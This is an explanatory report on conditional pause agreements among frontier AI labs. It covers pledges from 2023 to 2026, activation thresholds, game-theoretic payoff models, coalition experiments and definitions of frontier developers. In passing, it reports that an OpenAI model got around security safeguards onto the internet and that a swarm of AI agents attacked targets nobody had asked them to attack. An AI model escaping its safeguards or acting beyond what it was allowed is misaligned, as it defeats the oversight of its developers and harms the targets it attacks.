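# Who must pause: participants, thresholds and excluded actors in a conditional AI pause agreement

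## What is a conditional pause, and who has offered one?

A conditional pause is a promise to stop or slow certain AI development if specified other parties do the same. The companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones) compete hard with each other, so a company that stops alone loses ground to the rest. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the work. An offer to stop together might relieve this pressure, but whether it can take effect depends on who the other parties are, how many of them have to stop, and who decides whether they have.

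People use the word "pause" for several different things. In a unilateral pause, a company stops for its own reasons, whatever its rivals do. Business Standard reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026, halting training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and onto the internet. In a legal ban, a government forbids the work, and the rule binds even companies that never agreed to it. In a slowdown, the work continues at a lower rate. A company can slow down alone, by agreement or under a law, so "conditional" refers to a lab's reason for holding back, whatever the extent. Many labs also have if-then safety policies, under which they hold back a model that their own tests show to be dangerous. The condition in these policies concerns the lab's own model and need not involve rivals.

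### Five choices in an activation condition

The activation condition is the part of an agreement that sets out what must be true before the duty to pause begins. Anyone drafting one has to settle five things, or else leave them for the parties to quarrel over later:

- Who is in the pool? A drafter can name companies or describe them ("major labs", say). The pool may or may not take in state-run projects, chip makers, cloud companies, and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An actor that could develop advanced AI and that the agreement does not bind is an outsider.
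- How many must commit? This is the participation threshold. It can be every member of the pool, a number, a share of something such as computing power, or a list of required participants without whom nothing starts.
- What must each one stop? It could be the training of new models, the use of a finished model to help build the next one, or public release. A lab can keep its word on one of these and race ahead on the other two.
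- Who makes the determination, that is, the formal finding that the condition now holds? Each company might judge for itself, or the parties might leave it to an auditor, a government or a vote.
- When does the duty end? It might end on a date, at a safety milestone, or as soon as one participant starts up again.

The answers depend on each other. Requiring everyone to commit is a modest threshold for three companies but nearly impossible to meet with thirty. A vague description of what has to stop also makes it harder to determine whether the condition has been met, since nobody can certify that a rival has stopped "frontier development" without knowing what that covers.

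### The offers and demands up to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but did not define "key actors". If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter committed no lab to anything, and no major lab stopped training in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones.

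Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed something much more worked-out later that year in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Suppose that a lab tests its new model and finds a dangerous capability. The lab pauses certain research and development, the other developers hear of the finding, and they pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme:

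1. Developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it.
2. Developers agree with each other in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed to pause if any one model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

A test result triggers the pause in all four. A lab stops because somebody's model has turned out to be dangerous, whereas under most of the 2026 wordings it would stop because the others had stopped. With Alaga and Schuett's trigger, no lab has to wait for a rival to move first. But the scheme needs agreed tests, and Alaga and Schuett also saw a serious obstacle in competition law, which restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. No group of labs has publicly adopted the scheme, and labs wrote their own policies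 instead. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each undertook to hold back its own model if it could not keep the risks within bounds, but none undertook to stop because a competitor's model had failed.

By March 2026 campaigners were targeting the labs' chief executives directly. A group called Stop the AI Race planned a protest for 21 March outside the offices of major AI companies. According to the notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, the organisers left Google DeepMind off the route because its head, Demis Hassabis, had "already informally agreed to something like this in principle". The notice adds that Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy stopped short of an explicit commitment. *Open Thread 424* considers the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

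Hassabis's position is hard to classify. The terms "informally" and "in principle" come from someone else's summary of it, and neither would help anyone hold him to it. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, counts him among the leaders who have "publicly supported the ability to slow down", which is weaker still, since a person can want the ability and never use it. The safest reading is that he has expressed willingness but made no promise on his company's behalf.

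The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined a second march in San Francisco that July, recorded the campaigners' exact demand in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). They want every major lab's chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Sloan admired the demand for its clarity, and it is very clear as a slogan. As an activation condition, it sets the highest possible threshold over a worldwide pool, so one unwilling major lab anywhere can keep the duty to pause from starting. Someone would also have to judge whether the other labs' commitments were credible, and the demand does not specify who.

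The wording of the condition also affects when a pause would start. Astral Codex Ten paraphrased the demand as a promise to stop if every other company "agrees to do so", which would require everyone to stop once the last company had signed. The wording that Sloan recorded, "does the same", requires the others to be pausing already. If all the chief executives signed that version, they could all keep training models without breaking it, because nobody else would have stopped yet. A start date would easily fix this.

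The closest a lab itself has come to offering a conditional pause is *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The Institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." frontier development. It undertook to do research and help build systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had actually stopped and that no bad actor was secretly using the pause to jump ahead. "If such systems existed," it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

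Sloan called this the campaigners' demand "encumbered by a few extra clauses", but those clauses matter a good deal. The company promises to do the research but says of the pause only "we expect that we would", so it would not break a promise if it didn't pause. "If such systems existed" puts another condition before the one about rivals, and the employees said bluntly in their statement a month later that the world lacked the tools. The condition about rivals also covers fewer labs than the campaigners' "every other major lab in the world", though who counts as "at or near the frontier" is disputed.

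*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismissed the June text as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This assumes that every rival must stop for the condition to be met. Anthropic did not write "every", "most" or "enough", so the critic may be right about how the company would apply the sentence, but nobody outside the company can tell.

*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, with 1,171 signatories by one count, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement contains no promise by any company and no condition that would trigger a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like labs to start designing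 the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's essays and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's; companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

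Anthropic made a unilateral promise only on the evaluators. The other two steps were proposals, and Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The essay therefore proposes a coordinated slowdown but does not commit Anthropic to stopping if others stop.

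The other labs responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Amodei among those who agreed that AI has to slow down. Such agreement between competitors is remarkable, but it is a much weaker commitment than promising to stop when named others stop.

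The next structured proposal came in November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He suggested that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and base the limits on this and other measurements. On OpenAI's main internal test set, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8 for its recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

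That proposal goes further than the June statement on what has to stop and when the duty ends, but it leaves out how many developers must sign up and who would check them. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across labs because they use different test data, and that it does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone. The proposal is for an industry standard, and OpenAI did not commit to stopping at any particular figure, either alone or with other developers.

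On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. This is in tension with the June statement, in which his own company called the option of a temporary pause good for the world. The two are compatible if he meant a general halt and the Institute meant a short, verified one, but he did not draw that distinction. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that does not depend on what its rivals do.

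Most of the essay is a request to legislators. Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Such a law would bind all covered developers at once, so no company would have to wait for another to act first.

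He also announced two steps that Anthropic had taken or would take on its own. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also adopt an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on improving later ones.

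Neither step depends on what any rival does. Amodei said the delay was for improving the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, carrying a Reuters report, says that Anthropic will extend the delay if its own safety and security progress falls short by January. The 14 days start when Anthropic finishes training a model, and Amodei said that the company may lengthen the period over time. Rivals might affect which models are delayed, since whether a model "advances the frontier" presumably depends on what other labs have built, but the delay doesn't require them to do anything and doesn't end if they race ahead.

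Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants any wait that the law imposes on everyone to last 60 to 90 days. He called the 14 days a small first step, so the difference may only reflect caution about an experiment. But one would also expect a company to accept a longer wait when its competitors share the burden.

Amodei thinks acting alone is worthwhile because of what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers reward a company for responsible practices and its competitors then copy them. A unilateral step would then need no activation condition, because imitation would replace the reciprocity that a conditional pause relies on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company which leads in order to set an example also pushes the others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could occur at once, but it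 would be surprising if admiration alone led competitors to copy a measure as expensive as a long halt in training.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It accepts that something was delayed, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there carries legal risk. It objects that the new steps leave out the rivals mentioned in the June wording, and that Anthropic still decides for itself when the work is good enough. On the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had perhaps just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied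 that an insider would expose a fake pause.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Business Standard, they also want safeguards in place before systems cross successive thresholds, and common standards so that a company that takes its time does not lose out to faster ones. OpenAI also pointed to its September pause, which it said had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, while the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve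 the companies they regulate.

Checked against the five choices, the texts that come closest to a pause by several labs look like this:

| Text | Kind | Pool | How many | What stops | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Request | "All key actors" | All | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | Open | After at least six months |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023, auditor version | Proposal | Developers that join | Open | Work related to the dangerous capability | A shared auditor | At agreed safety thresholds |
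| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Demand | Major labs worldwide | Every one | Frontier model development | Open | Open |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Expectation | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Open | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Open, but verification must exist | Open ("temporarily") |
| OpenAI (Pachocki), November 2026 | Proposal | Frontier model developers | Open | Development past a measured limit | Open | At a monitoring milestone |

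No agreement among labs to pause together was in force in early December 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia made voluntary commitments on safety practices. It also reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, but the campaign binds nobody. Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the results: an external auditor for each company by the end of the year, then minimum standards for internal controls and a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones requires a company to stop or slow its training, whatever the other five do.

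## Why does one lab's decision depend on how many others pause?

The competing labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all cooperated. A lab in that position would keep training even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. An assurance game is easier to solve because each player would rather cooperate if the others do, and holds back only for fear of cooperating alone. Labs in an assurance game mainly need reliable information about whether the others will pause, whereas labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need a reason not to keep training while their rivals pause.

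Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, shows that an ordinary prisoner's dilemma contains both problems, free-riding and the fear of wasted effort. His example is a town that must build a dike six feet high to keep out a flood. If the others build it, a townsman gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. If they don't, he loses 100 by helping and nothing by staying at home. He therefore stays at home in both cases, but for different reasons. When the others build, he is free-riding, enjoying the result of their effort without adding his own. When they don't, he is avoiding wasted work, so even a man who would never knowingly free-ride stays at home if he doubts his neighbours.

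The mayor can remove the fear of wasted work by announcing that building will start only if enough people turn up. An activation condition does the same for labs by ensuring that none pauses alone. But the townsman still gets 950 if the others build the dike without him and only 900 if he helps, so he hopes they will do it without him. If the mayor instead requires everyone to turn up before work starts, staying at home gets him 0 because there will be no dike, so he has no reason to free-ride.

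Even then, the town may never build its dike, because nobody has a reason to go to the town hall if they expect everyone else to stay at home. Tabarrok points out that if agreeing involves even a small inconvenience, such as the walk to the hall, the game has two equilibria, one where everyone contributes and one where nobody does. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing course alone.

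Conditional promises between labs work the same way. If five labs each promise to pause if the other four do, they keep their word if all five pause and also if none does, as with the campaigners' "does the same" wording. Which happens depends on what the labs expect of each other. Signing might bring a lab only some legal fees and awkward questions from investors, but that is enough to deter it if it expects the others not to sign.

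Whether a lab faces a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on what it expects to gain by continuing after all the others stop. If it expects to take the market at a tolerable risk, it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If its leaders think the race will probably end in disaster even for the winner, they would rather stop with everyone else and need only assurance that the others will stop too. Axios quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Anyone who believes that has little reason to want a solo lead, though the company's investors may see it differently.

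Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns that people often mistake prisoner's dilemmas between countries for the easier kind of game and conclude that cooperation isn't much of a challenge. It seems wiser to plan for the dilemma, because an agreement that can survive free-riding will also work among labs that never meant to free-ride, while one designed for those labs won't necessarily survive free-riding.

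### Five equal labs

Suppose there are five labs of equal size. Each time one pauses, the race becomes less dangerous and all five gain 3, including the lab that pauses. That lab also loses 10 in sales, staff and market position. (The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured the real quantities.) Pausing therefore leaves a lab 7 worse off, whatever the others do. But the five labs together gain 15 from each pause and lose 10, so every additional pause leaves the group 5 better off, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

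| Labs that pause | Payoff to each pausing lab | Payoff to each lab that continues | Payoff to each pausing lab if every outsider costs it 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pausing | 0 | none pausing |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | −19 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | −13 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | −7 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | none continuing | 5 |

If only three labs pause, each gets 9 − 10 = −1 and would have done better if nobody had paused. If four pause, each gets 12 − 10 = 2, so the pause is worthwhile for them. The fifth lab then gets 12 without pausing.

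Now suppose the labs can sign an agreement that takes effect once four have signed. If exactly four sign, each is pivotal, meaning its decision alone determines whether the threshold is met. Withdrawing would end the pause and cut a lab's payoff from 2 to 0, so all four stay in. The fifth lab stays out because joining would cut its payoff from 12 to 5. If all five had signed, none would be pivotal, and any one of them could raise its payoff from 5 to 12 by leaving while the other four kept pausing. So an agreement with a threshold of four tends to end up with four members, even though five would do more good. It may also end up with none, since each lab would prefer to be the one left out and may wait for the others to sign first.

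A threshold of five solves the free-riding problem. The pause takes effect only if all five labs join, so each gets 5 and none can stay out and collect 12. But this also gives each lab a veto. One chief executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or who wants a concession on something else, can stop the other four from pausing.

Suppose each pause brings every lab a benefit *b* and costs the pausing lab *c*. When *n* labs pause, each of them gets *nb* − *c*, so the pause is worthwhile once *n* is at least *c*/*b*. The smallest worthwhile coalition is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number, here 10/3 rounded up to 4. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, show that this is also the only stable size, apart from no coalition at all, when identical players first choose whether to join and the members then decide together whether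 to contribute. Members stay because the coalition would stop contributing if one of them left. Outsiders have no reason to join because the members would contribute anyway.

So far an outsider has gained from the pause without hurting anyone. In a real market it would also take customers and researchers from the labs that had paused. Suppose each outsider reduces every pausing lab's payoff by a further 3. Four pausing labs now get 12 − 10 − 3 = −1 each, so a pause is worthwhile only if all five labs join. With *N* labs in total and a loss of *d* per outsider, at least (*c* + *dN*)/(*b* + *d*) labs must join. Here that is 25/6, or just over four, so all five are needed.

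Fiercer competition removes the opportunity to free-ride. The fifth lab can no longer hope to get 12 while the others pause, because they won't pause without it. But this also makes unanimity the only option and the pause very fragile. If there is a sixth lab of the same size that will never join, the five willing labs still get 2 each. If there is also a seventh, they get −1 each, so two permanent outsiders are enough to prevent a pause that all five original labs wanted.

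### Choosing a threshold and making it hold

In the five-lab example, each further pause does the same amount of good, but a pause might achieve nothing until enough labs have joined, for instance if any one of the remaining labs would build the dangerous system anyway. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied public goods that a group gets only if enough players each make a fixed contribution. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute, whether or not players get a refund when too few contribute. When players choose at random whether to contribute, a refund allows equilibria with a higher expected number of contributors.

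A lab that signs a conditional pause loses nothing if too few others join. But a lab that has already stopped cannot recover the lost months, which is another reason to set a common start date.

Agreeing in advance who will contribute also matters. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyses the version without refunds, with identical players who cannot arrange who will join. In the equilibria it considers, each player joins with the same probability. A player is pivotal if the group reaches the threshold only when that player joins, and joining is worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost of joining divided by the benefit. If four of five labs must join and each does so with probability *p*, a given lab is pivotal with probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*), which is at most about 42%. If pausing costs a lab more than that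 share of what the pause is worth to it, the only such equilibrium is that nobody joins. With ten labs and the same threshold, the maximum falls to about 27%. Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for a fixed threshold, the chance of success in the best such equilibrium falls as the group grows. Each player becomes more inclined to leave joining to others, and this outweighs the larger number of potential volunteers.

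All this assumes that the labs will comply with the agreement. No court can force countries to comply with a treaty, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties would hold because no member wanted to leave. Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource.

His 1999 article adds that cooperation is often harder when the gains from it are largest. In the five-lab example, if the benefit of each pause rises from 3 to 6, two labs are enough to make pausing worthwhile (12 − 10 = 2). The stable coalition then shrinks from four labs to two, and the other three get 12 each without pausing. Together the five get 40, but they would get 100 if they all paused. In the original example they got 20 out of a possible 25.

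A threshold of five would avoid this waste if the labs could be relied on to enforce it. Barrett objects to theories that assume parties never renegotiate, since real parties often do. Under the original payoffs, if one lab leaves an agreement with a threshold of five, the other four are supposed to resume training. But they would get 2 each by continuing to pause and 0 by resuming, so they would do better to lower the threshold to four. The fifth lab can foresee this, so the threat to resume is credible only when four labs really are too few to gain from pausing, as they are when outsiders do damage. A demand for unanimity is therefore more credible among close rivals than among firms that barely compete.

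The labs could also penalize any lab that stays out. Barrett notes that trade sanctions against countries outside a treaty can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country prefers to join once a significant number of others have. In the five-lab example, a penalty of 8 would cut the outsider's payoff from 12 to 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by joining. All five would then pause under a threshold of four, and none would have a veto. But sanctions usually also hurt those who impose them, which makes threats of heavy sanctions hard to believe.

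Even parties that hope to free-ride can have reason to accept a participation threshold. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models the threshold as something countries choose before deciding whether to sign. Among the five labs, even one that plans to stay out should welcome a threshold of four, because it gets 12 if the other four pause under that threshold and nothing if they don't. A lab that doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside should prefer a threshold of five, which gives it a certain 5. If each lab is equally likely to be the outsider, a threshold of four gives it only 4 on average. The labs should therefore settle the threshold early, before any of them can be confident of getting the free ride.

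Tabarrok's own remedy for the fear that nobody else will sign is a dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signed if too few others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a donor who would pay $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If he signs, he gains $20 when the others donate and gets the sponsor's bonus when they don't. Suppose a sponsor offered each of the five labs 1 for signing an agreement with a threshold of five that then failed. Signing would bring a lab 5 if the others signed and 1 if they didn't, while refusing would bring 0 in both cases. A lab should therefore sign whatever it expects of its rivals, so the expectation that others will refuse is no longer self-fulfilling. If all five labs reason this way, they all sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

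A dominant assurance contract depends on knowing what the good is worth to each participant. Tabarrok works out a case in which a large group of people have private valuations spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The contract then succeeds only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the contribution. For a frontier lab, the sponsor would have to be ready to pay roughly what a pause would have cost the lab. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* similarly argues that these contracts won't raise much money where it is hard to identify enough people who value the good above some minimum. Cato Unbound reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods, but the sponsor didn't have to insure anyone against falling behind in an AI race.

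### What players do in experiments

Burger and Kolstad tested their rule on 80 students in groups of ten. In each round, students chose whether to join a coalition, which then voted on whether to put all its members' tokens into a public project or keep them. Each token in the project paid every student in the group either 0.3 or 0.6 of what its owner would have earned by keeping it. The rule predicts a coalition of four at the lower return, which matches the 3-to-10 ratio in the five-lab example, and a coalition of two at the higher return.

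With the lower return, coalitions averaged 3.5 members, close to the prediction. With the higher return, they averaged 5.1, more than double the predicted size. Coalitions therefore grew when there was more to gain, whereas the theory predicts that they should shrink. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade labs that the benefits of a pause are large. But having coalitions raised average contributions only modestly, from 41.1% to 48.1% of the tokens, and coalitions shrank towards the end of the game.

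Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, found something more troubling for a partial pause. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, they first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish any member who failed to contribute in full. Those willing to join learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation formed only if they all then agreed to it. Anyone who had stayed out could free-ride unpunished. The theory predicted organisations of three members in one treatment and two in the other.

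About 75% of the organisations that formed included all four players. When all four were willing to join, they set one up 69% of the time in the first treatment and 91% in the second. When one or two players stayed out, the rates were below 23% and 38%. The remaining players often turned down an arrangement that would have paid them, apparently because somebody else would have had a free ride. If lab executives feel the same way, four of five labs might refuse to pause, giving up a gain of 2 each, because the fifth would collect 12. The smallest coalition that would benefit its members may then be too small to form in practice. Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how a board of directors would act, but resentment of a rival's free ride doesn't seem limited to students.

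Asking for less, such as a slowdown instead of a halt, may not attract reluctant labs. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players joined coalitions with strict requirements, and that relaxing the requirements did not attract more. It helped to let each member propose a minimum contribution and to make the lowest proposal binding on all. Similarly, each lab might name the longest pause it would accept, and all of them would adopt the shortest one named. The pause might be very short, but every participant would have had a say in the terms.

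*No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that refunds worked relatively poorly when players could choose afterwards whether to take them. An automatic rule, under which no duty begins until the threshold is met, therefore looks safer than an exit right that lets each signatory decide later whether to stay bound. In all these experiments, players knew the payoffs and could work out how many contributors would make the effort worthwhile, but people behave differently when they have to guess.

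### How real labs differ

Real labs are not equal. Suppose the leading lab's pause is worth 7 to everyone and each of the other four labs' pauses is worth only 2. The leader and any two others are then enough for a worthwhile pause, since each gains 1 (11 − 10), while the four smaller labs would each lose 2 if they paused without the leader (8 − 10). An agreement that took effect once any four labs had signed could therefore leave all its members worse off. In this case, the equal-lab model overstates how many labs must join and understates how much it matters which ones do. It may also understate how much the leader gives up by pausing. If that were 16 instead of 10, the leader would refuse even a complete pause unless somebody compensated it.

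The simple models also make partial pauses look too easy because they leave out the possibility that the first lab to reach some level of AI takes nearly everything. Such a prize makes each outsider far more harmful to the labs that stop. In the five-lab example, four labs are enough only while the fifth's harm to each of them is no more than 2. If a sixth lab outside the agreement does more than 5 in harm to each member, even a pause by all five is no longer worthwhile. The exception is when the labs believe the prize would destroy its winner, since then nobody wants to race for it alone.

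A pivotal lab stays in the pause because the others would notice its departure and resume. If it can train in secret, the others keep pausing and it free rides. In the five-lab pause, a lab that cheats secretly gets 12 instead of 5. If discovery would end the pause at once and leave every lab with 0, cheating has no expected advantage when the chance of discovery is at least 7 in 12, or about 58%. In a four-lab pause, the cheat gets 9 instead of 2, so the chance must be at least 7 in 9, or about 78%. A smaller coalition therefore needs better verification than a larger one, because its members have less to lose if it collapses.

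Repeated play is the one omission that makes these models too pessimistic. Most of them describe a single decision, but labs can watch each other month after month and respond to a violation by resuming their own work. In theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation this way. Barrett points out that this result does not generally hold when three or more players can renegotiate, so it helps five labs less than it would help two. Cooperation also depends on the threat of future retaliation, which a lab has little reason to worry about if it expects its next model to settle the race.

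## Which developers count as being at the frontier?

Anthropic's June offer depends on what "other developers at or near the frontier" do, and nobody has settled what that phrase means. A drafter could replace it with a list of names. Otherwise the agreement needs a cutoff based on some measure, such as training compute, a model's test scores, a company's revenue or spending, or how many months a company is behind the leader. Each of these would cover a different set of developers, and a requirement that everyone take part is useless until the parties agree on who that includes.

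| Test | Who can check it | How a company stays just outside | What makes it date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Anyone | It declines to sign, or moves the work to a new company | New entrants, mergers, departing staff |
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders mostly estimate | It trains just under the line | Cheaper training methods |
| Measured capability | Anyone with access to the model | It keeps its best model private | New tests every few months |
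| Revenue or spending | Auditors, from the accounts | It sells nothing yet | Growth of the industry, fairly slowly |
| Months behind the leader | Anyone with scores going back years | It keeps its best model private | Changes in the leader's speed, and the pause itself |

### The lists that already exist

Four lists could serve as a starting point. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Those six companies were also among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments, along with xAI, IBM, Samsung, the French developer Mistral, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) and five others. The White House accord of September 2026 has six signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* is a list of people, but it names their employers.

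| Company | Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | Seoul, original signatories | White House accord, 2026 | Employer of a leading signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | |
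| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | Yes | No | |
| Thinking Machines | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | |

The last column has blanks because more than a thousand people signed and the table counts only the most prominent, so an employer's absence there proves nothing. An employer's presence doesn't prove much either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. *Pacing the Frontier* also includes a comment from the chief scientist of Inherent, a company on none of the other lists.

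Only four companies appear in every column, but at least nineteen appear in at least one. If every frontier developer must join, an agreement would be hard to negotiate with four companies and hopeless with nineteen.

The lists were made for other purposes, which explains some of their oddities. Nvidia signed the accord, although it is mainly a chip maker. Microsoft did not sign, although it has trained a base model (the product of pretraining, before any further training) that is about level with the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one measure described below. A pause that copied the accord's membership would therefore bind Nvidia but not Microsoft.

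If an agreement lists developers by name, nobody can argue about whether a company is on the list, but the list goes out of date quickly. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft. Thinking Machines did not exist until the following year. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so a list that names xAI needs a clause about successors, or a corporate reorganisation could end the duty to pause. A list also needs a rule for adding new developers, which has to use one of the other tests.

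### Compute and money in the statutes

Legislators have already had to define frontier developers, and they usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Rule | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual gross revenue, for the heavier duties |
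| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's proposed federal rule | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

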